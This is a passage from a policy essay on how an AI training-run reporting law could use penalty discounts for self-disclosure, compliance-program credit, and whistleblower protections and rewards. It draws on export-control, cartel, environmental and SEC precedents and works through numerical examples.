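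A company that narrowly misses these conditions can usually get a non-prosecution agreement, in which the government drops the case if the company keeps certain promises. The agreement comes with a fine 50% to 75% below the bottom of the sentencing guidelines' range. The policy is a large change for export cases. The department's National Security Division had long seen these offenses as uniquely serious and offered less leniency, according to *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures* (Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van, 2026).

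Bosch was the division's first case under the policy. In its June letter declining to prosecute, the Department of Justice (2026) cited the company's early disclosure, its cooperation, its 66 new compliance employees and the BIS penalty. Bosch also had to give up its entire $11.4 million pre-tax profit from the sales, but the department counted $7.8 million of what Bosch paid BIS toward this.

Taking only the firm's $200 million gain would also be a good rule in the example. The gain equals the firm's average cost of silence, which is exactly what it should pay under the theory, and officials wouldn't have to estimate the detection probability. They would still have to estimate the gain, and the firm would dispute their estimate.

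Extreme Networks, a maker of networking equipment, received a whistleblower's report in April 2022 about sales that turned out to involve a Russian weapons manufacturer. It told the government that October, days before a journalist published the story. The Justice Department judged the disclosure too late for a declination, so the company got a non-prosecution agreement instead and paid about $976,000 (Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026)).

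The policy matters mainly to AI developers that have lied about a run or falsified its logs, since simply failing to file may not be a crime. A developer that confesses only to the agency that collects the reports generally wouldn't qualify for credit, so it would have to tell prosecutors too. The Bosch letter doesn't protect individuals. An executive who ordered staff to hide a run could face prison if the company confessed, so the board should not let anyone involved in the violation decide whether to confess.

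### Evidence from cartels and polluters

The best-known test of leniency is cartel enforcement. Since 1993, the first cartel member to confess before an investigation begins has automatically escaped criminal prosecution in the United States. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, modeled how discoveries should change over time. If leniency works, discoveries should jump as members confess, then fall below their old level as fewer cartels form. Miller applied the model to all the charging documents the government had issued over 20 years, and the results fit that pattern.

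Other changes in enforcement could have contributed to the pattern, and Steffen Brenner didn't find the same effect when he studied Europe's 1996 leniency program. Leslie Marx, Claudio Mezzetti and Robert Marshall estimated in 2015 that 80% to 90% of American leniency applications arrived after the government had opened an investigation. Leniency may therefore depend on firms' existing fear of investigators, rather than replace the need for investigations.

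Cartel members also confess because they fear that another member will confess first. A developer that hides a training run alone has no partner to fear, though it may worry that an employee might report the run first. If the developer rents its chips, the law could create a similar race between the developer and its cloud provider by giving the full penalty discount only to the first to confess.

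The US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy is a closer match for a reporting law because a single company can use it. The agency waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it. The agency can still collect the money the company saved by breaking the rule.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) examined companies that disclosed violations and promised to police themselves. Regulators shifted enforcement away from these companies, and the companies' compliance and environmental performance then improved. An earlier version of the study found that they had fewer abnormal events that caused toxic pollution, but the evidence was strong only at facilities with clean records, and there was none at those with worse histories.

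The companies chose to disclose, so some may have been improving anyway. The study also can't show whether companies reported their worst violations. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in 2004 that violations disclosed under the policy were typically minor compared with those the agency found itself. A penalty discount for AI developers might similarly lead to many corrected forms but few reports of secret runs.

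### Corrections, late reports and confessions

A developer that promptly corrects an honest estimate, for example because its chips ran faster than expected, should pay no fine. A fine would only encourage it to delay its estimates or make them vague.

A firm that reports late in good faith should get a warning the first time and a small daily fee for any later offense. But at $10,000 a day, the example firm could keep a 100-day run secret until it ended by paying $1 million. This leniency should therefore stop after about two weeks, unless the firm can show that it didn't know it owed a report.

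The right discount for deliberate concealment depends on when the firm confesses. In the table's hypothetical case, the firm has made only $40 million of its $200 million gain by day 50 and would lose the rest by confessing, and an official inquiry raises the detection probability to 60%.

| When the firm confesses | Gain it keeps | Highest fine it would accept | Discount from $800 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
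| Day 50 of training | $40 million | $40 million | 95% |
| After release, before any inquiry | $200 million | $200 million | 75% |
| After an inquiry begins | $200 million | $480 million | 40% |

Even with the 95% discount, the fine equals the gain that the firm keeps, so the discount doesn't reward concealment. It also gives the firm a reason to report the violation while officials can still act.

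Getting firms to report old violations is harder. If the detection probability drops to 5% after four years, the firm would be willing to pay at most $40 million to confess, but offering larger discounts for older violations would encourage every firm to wait. A legislature probably has to accept that some old runs will stay hidden.

BIS's 180-day deadline for the full account would be too slow for training runs, since a 100-day run could end before the account arrived. A developer should have to send the operation count, dates and chip locations within days of its first notice, and could have two months to send the rest. It should lose its credit if it presents concealment as a late filing.

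The law also has to define "voluntary" for a report that the firm already owed. The simplest rule gives credit for any overdue report that arrives before officials ask about the run. If a legally required auditor finds the run first, the firm's report is not voluntary and should earn less credit.

### Compliance programs

A firm can report only the violations it knows about, and penalties can discourage it from looking for them. Suppose an engineer accidentally leaves a run out of a report, and the fine for such a mistake is $10 million. If the firm doesn't look for the mistake and the chance of detection is 25%, the mistake costs it $2.5 million on average. If an internal audit finds the mistake and the firm reports it in exchange for a 50% discount, the firm pays $5 million, so it would do better not to run the audit.

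BIS has warned companies against this kind of "self-blinding," according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Feds Again Encourage Self-Disclosure of Export Control and Sanctions Violations*. BIS also considers the quality of a company's compliance program when it sets a penalty. The environmental audit policy rewards companies more directly for looking for violations. A company that finds a violation through systematic checks can avoid the punitive part of the fine entirely, while one that finds it by chance gets 75% off that part. A training-run law could reduce the fine to zero for honest omissions that a developer's own checks uncover.

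Firms could get credit for compliance programs that exist only on paper. A developer can buy a policy manual and a training video for far less than the credit is worth. Bosch had a trade compliance team, but its American export-control staff had two people when the violations occurred.

Regulators should therefore assess what a firm's compliance program can detect. They could check whether compliance staff can read the job logs and report to the board without going through the executives in charge of training. With the board's consent, they could also have an engineer mislabel a large test job and see whether the program detects it. If the program finds a hidden run and managers then conceal the finding, the firm should get no credit for the program.

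### Firms that keep confessing

A firm that reports ten late filings may be careless, or it may have better checks than a rival that reports none. Officials should look at whether the same error recurs, and shouldn't count honest corrections against the firm.

Repeated concealment warrants more suspicion. The Justice Department treats a criminal case in the previous five years, or one involving similar misconduct at any time, as an aggravating circumstance. In 2024, BIS stopped limiting its review of a company's history to five years. Toffel and Short's finding about facilities with poor records supports this suspicion.

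But reducing the discount for a second offense can backfire. If the penalty stayed at $800 million and the detection probability at 25%, cutting the discount from 75% to 50% would lead the example firm to hide its second violation. Congress could instead double the maximum penalty for a second offense to $1.6 billion and keep the 75% discount. The firm would then pay $400 million to confess, twice the earlier amount but no more than it would pay on average if it hid the violation.

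### Too little to discount

A $1 million cap on fines, like California's, gives a firm almost no reason to report its own violation. Even if the state waived the whole fine, the example firm would save only $250,000 on average. Its lawyers might charge more than that to prepare the disclosure, and any delay to the model's release would cost far more.

BIS can offer much more credit because its maximum penalty is twice the value of the transaction. Its enforcement chief, David Peters, nevertheless said in 2026 that these penalties "are not enough to punish and deter bad actors," according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. A state that raised its cap to $800 million without adding a discount would instead discourage self-reporting, because a firm that had already hidden a run would risk the full amount by confessing.

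## Whistleblower protection and rewards

A firm that leaves a training run out of its filings can't hide it from the people who work on it. Engineers restart the jobs after failures, accountants pay for the power, and contractors repair the chips. A government can forbid employers to punish these people for coming forward, and can pay them for information. AI laws so far offer protection but no rewards, and the protection often excludes the people most likely to know about a hidden run.

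### What insiders add

Suppose 20 people know that the example firm hasn't reported its run, and each has a 5% chance of telling the government. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

If half of these tips led to a fine, the firm's chance of detection would rise from 25% to about 49%, and the penalty needed to deter it would fall from $800 million to about $408 million.

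The real effect is probably smaller because colleagues share a boss and a stake in the company's value, and tend to stay silent together. Hundreds of people may also know about the run without knowing that the firm never reported it. If the firm had to show the run's filing number to its staff as well as to its cloud provider, an engineer on a run without a number would know something was wrong.

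Employees expose a good deal of corporate misconduct. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. Of the employees the researchers could identify, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

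AI researchers who speak out can lose equity as well as salary. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a "right to warn." According to LawAI, they argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them weren't yet regulated. A reporting duty would partly solve this, because an employee could point to a missing report without proving that the model was dangerous.

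### SB 53's narrow protection

California's SB 53 protects a "covered employee," which it defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." That includes a safety researcher but probably not the engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster, who may be the best witness to a hidden run. Contractors aren't covered either, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed their removal among the late changes made in response to the bill's opponents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that such amendments left critics without safeguards they had sought.

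To be protected under SB 53, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to look into the problem, but does not cover reports to journalists.

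SB 53's whistleblower rules are poorly suited to reports of hidden training runs. Hiding a run doesn't by itself violate SB 53, so to be protected for reporting one, an employee would need reason to believe that the run posed a catastrophic risk. Employees not covered by these rules can still use California's general whistleblower law, but that law protects reports of legal violations, and hiding a run may not be one.

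Large developers must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. The developer has to update anyone who files a report monthly on its investigation, and share the reports quarterly with its officers and directors, withholding each report from those accused in it. The channel will sometimes offer little anonymity, because if only five people knew about a run, their managers could probably guess who had reported it.

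The rules on proof are stronger. An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. This matters because employers can usually give another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections played no part. She denies the discrimination.

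A court can protect the employee while the case continues, and it must consider whether the firm's conduct would frighten others into silence. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees. But SB 53's $1 million penalty doesn't cover retaliation, so the attorney general can't seek it from a developer for firing a whistleblower.

### New York, Washington and Brussels

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. Section 740 of the Labor Law protects current and former employees and many independent contractors who report a violation of law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. They must normally try to tell their employer before going to the government. The law waives this step if they reasonably expect the employer to destroy evidence, as a firm hiding a training run might.

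The June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill now before the U.S. House of Representatives has none. Its confidential channel for the public to report critical safety incidents is no substitute, because the Under Secretary wouldn't have to read those reports, and an unreported training run isn't a critical safety incident. The bill wouldn't directly override state whistleblower laws, but it would block many of the state duties whose violation an employee might report.

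The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill most of these gaps. It covers contractors and current and former employees, and protects reports to supervisors, regulators, law enforcement and Congress. It protects reports of any violation of federal law related to AI development, so a worker who exposed a hidden run would qualify if Congress had made reporting mandatory. It also protects reports of a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, with no threshold of 50 deaths.

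Under the bill, a worker would complain to the Labor Department and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department hadn't issued a final decision within 180 days. A worker who won would get the job back and twice the lost pay, with interest. For a researcher who earned $600,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months, that would be $1.8 million before interest. The researcher might have to recover any lost equity through the bill's separate provision for compensatory damages.

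Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Congress was still working on it in early December.

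Trahan has since helped introduce a separate bill, described in Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The October bill would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, which would include most AI developers.

In November 2025, the European Union's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymously reporting suspected violations of the AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people from retaliation for reporting such violations. The directive covers contractors and former workers, and sometimes protects people who go public, for example when authorities have failed to act on an earlier report. It doesn't provide for rewards.

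### How rewards work

The best-known reward program is the SEC's, which Congress created in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act. A person who voluntarily gives the agency original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The agency investigates and brings the case. Lawfare contrasts this with *qui tam* laws, under which individuals sue the violator themselves. The main example is the False Claims Act.

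The table applies the SEC's percentages to fines for a hidden run.

| Fine collected | Reward at 10% | Reward at 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| $3 million | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| $800 million | $80 million | $240 million |

The first row overstates the reward, because the SEC pays whistleblowers only when sanctions exceed $1 million, not when they equal it. If California copied the SEC's program without raising SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, an employee who exposed a single violation could never receive a reward.

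How large a reward must be depends on what the employee risks. For example, a researcher with $2 million in equity might estimate a 50% chance of losing it and a 40% chance that the tip leads to a fine. The expected loss is $1 million, so the reward has to be at least $2.5 million. That requires a fine of about $8.3 million if the researcher receives 30% of it, or $25 million at 10%. A fine far too small to deter the example firm can therefore still pay for a useful tip. A cautious researcher would want more, since the loss might come years before the reward.

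Percentage rewards work badly with daily penalties because the potential reward grows while an employee waits to report. With a penalty of $1 million a day and a maximum award of 30 percent, an employee who reports the run on day 10 can expect at most $3 million, while one who waits until day 800 could receive $240 million. Officials would much rather have the tip on day 10. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and an AI regulator would need the same power.

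A fixed reward would remove the incentive to wait. If the regulator paid $5 million for a tip that exposed a hidden run, a researcher would have enough reason to report it at once, even if the law capped the fine at $1 million. The regulator could also pay the reward when a tip leads only to an injunction, or when the developer can't pay a fine. But a fixed sum would be far too high for a tip about a late form, and might be too low to persuade an executive with $50 million in equity. The best rule may be a fixed minimum for exposing deliberate concealment, plus a share of any large fine.

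Fixed rewards also need a source of money. The SEC pays its awards from a fund of penalties collected from violators, but an AI regulator overseeing a handful of firms might collect no penalties for years. Congress could instead fund the rewards with fees on large developers. If one tip a year earned a $5 million reward, ten developers would each pay $500,000 a year.

### The chip-smuggling bill

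Congress is considering SEC-style rewards for tips about illegal exports. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines BIS collects because of their tips. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a tip was credible and would have to update the whistleblower every 30 days. According to govinfo, the Senate took up the bill by unanimous consent on May 20, 2026. Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* announced that the bill had passed and gone to the House.

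Rewards under this bill could be very large, because BIS can fine a company twice the value of a transaction. The *Issue Brief* from IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, gives the example of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which may face a $1 billion fine over chips that reached Huawei through front companies. A whistleblower could have earned up to $300 million for exposing those sales. The bill wouldn't apply to a training run on legally purchased chips in Texas, but Congress could copy its terms into a reporting law.

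The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no rewards. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes that AI employees may still be able to use the Dodd-Frank Act if their company violates securities law. A tip that a listed developer had lied to its investors about complying with a reporting duty might therefore qualify for an SEC award.

### Evidence that money matters

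Dyck, Morse and Zingales compared industries to see whether rewards bring out more whistleblowers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and employees can often sue under the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

Jetson Leder-Luis studied Medicare spending after successful False Claims Act cases. In the types of fraud he examined, the government recovered about $1.9 billion in settlements, and he estimated that the cases deterred around $18 billion in further spending over five years. Those were important, successful cases, so the average whistleblower suit probably achieves less. Medicare has billing records that show when a fraud stops, but nobody has comparable records of hidden training runs.

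Quick enforcement matters more for training runs than for most frauds. Andrew Call and three colleagues found in 2018 that regulators began enforcement proceedings for financial misrepresentation sooner when a whistleblower was involved. Penalties were also higher, but that may be partly because employees are more willing to report the worst cases.

### False tips and staged violations

A reward of $80 million could tempt people to exaggerate or invent violations. The SEC makes whistleblowers swear that their information is true, bans people who repeatedly file frivolous claims, and pays only if a case succeeds. An AI regulator could check many tips quickly by asking for the training run's job logs and power records.

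A harder problem is that an employee could cause a violation in order to report it. IAPS considers this highly unlikely because the reward comes out of the wrongdoer's penalty, but the firm pays that penalty, so an engineer who secretly mislabeled a run could still profit. The law should exclude from the reward calculation any penalties for conduct that the whistleblower planned or directed, as the SEC's rules do. An employee who merely followed orders should remain eligible, because people who helped hide a run often have the best evidence.

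### Model secrets

Developers worry that whistleblowers will leak valuable or dangerous information. A report of a hidden run needs only the dates, the location and a rough operation count, so the regulator could tell whistleblowers not to send weights or code. Federal law already protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation.

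Going public is riskier than other reporting. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), from a group that supports AI whistleblowers, proposes protecting public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This protection is reasonable as a last resort if it covers only what the public needs to know. For example, an employee could reveal that a dangerous run exists without publishing the training method.

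### Whether employees will bypass the firm

The SEC's experience suggests that rewards do not lead most employees to skip internal channels, which companies also fear because it would leave managers no chance to fix honest mistakes. IAPS reports that three-quarters of the SEC program's whistleblowers in fiscal 2021 had first raised their concerns internally. The SEC gives credit for reporting internally, and an employee can still receive an award if the company then reports itself.

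Protection has to cover internal reports as well. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who told only a manager wasn't covered. SB 53 and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act both cover internal reports.

When a company deliberately hides a training run, reporting it to the government first is often the better choice, because telling the executives who ordered the concealment could give them time to delete the logs.

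### Agreements that buy silence

Developers have good reasons to make employees sign confidentiality agreements, but these agreements can also stop people from reporting crimes. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures. The federal bill bars contracts from waiving its protections, including contracts that require arbitration before a worker seeks relief.

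Making an agreement unenforceable may not be enough, because an employee who has signed it may not know that it is void. The SEC can also penalize a firm for the agreement itself, without showing that it kept anyone silent. In 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements that barred clients from volunteering information to the agency. A training-run law could impose similar penalties and require developers to write to everyone who had signed such an agreement, including former employees, to tell them it is void.
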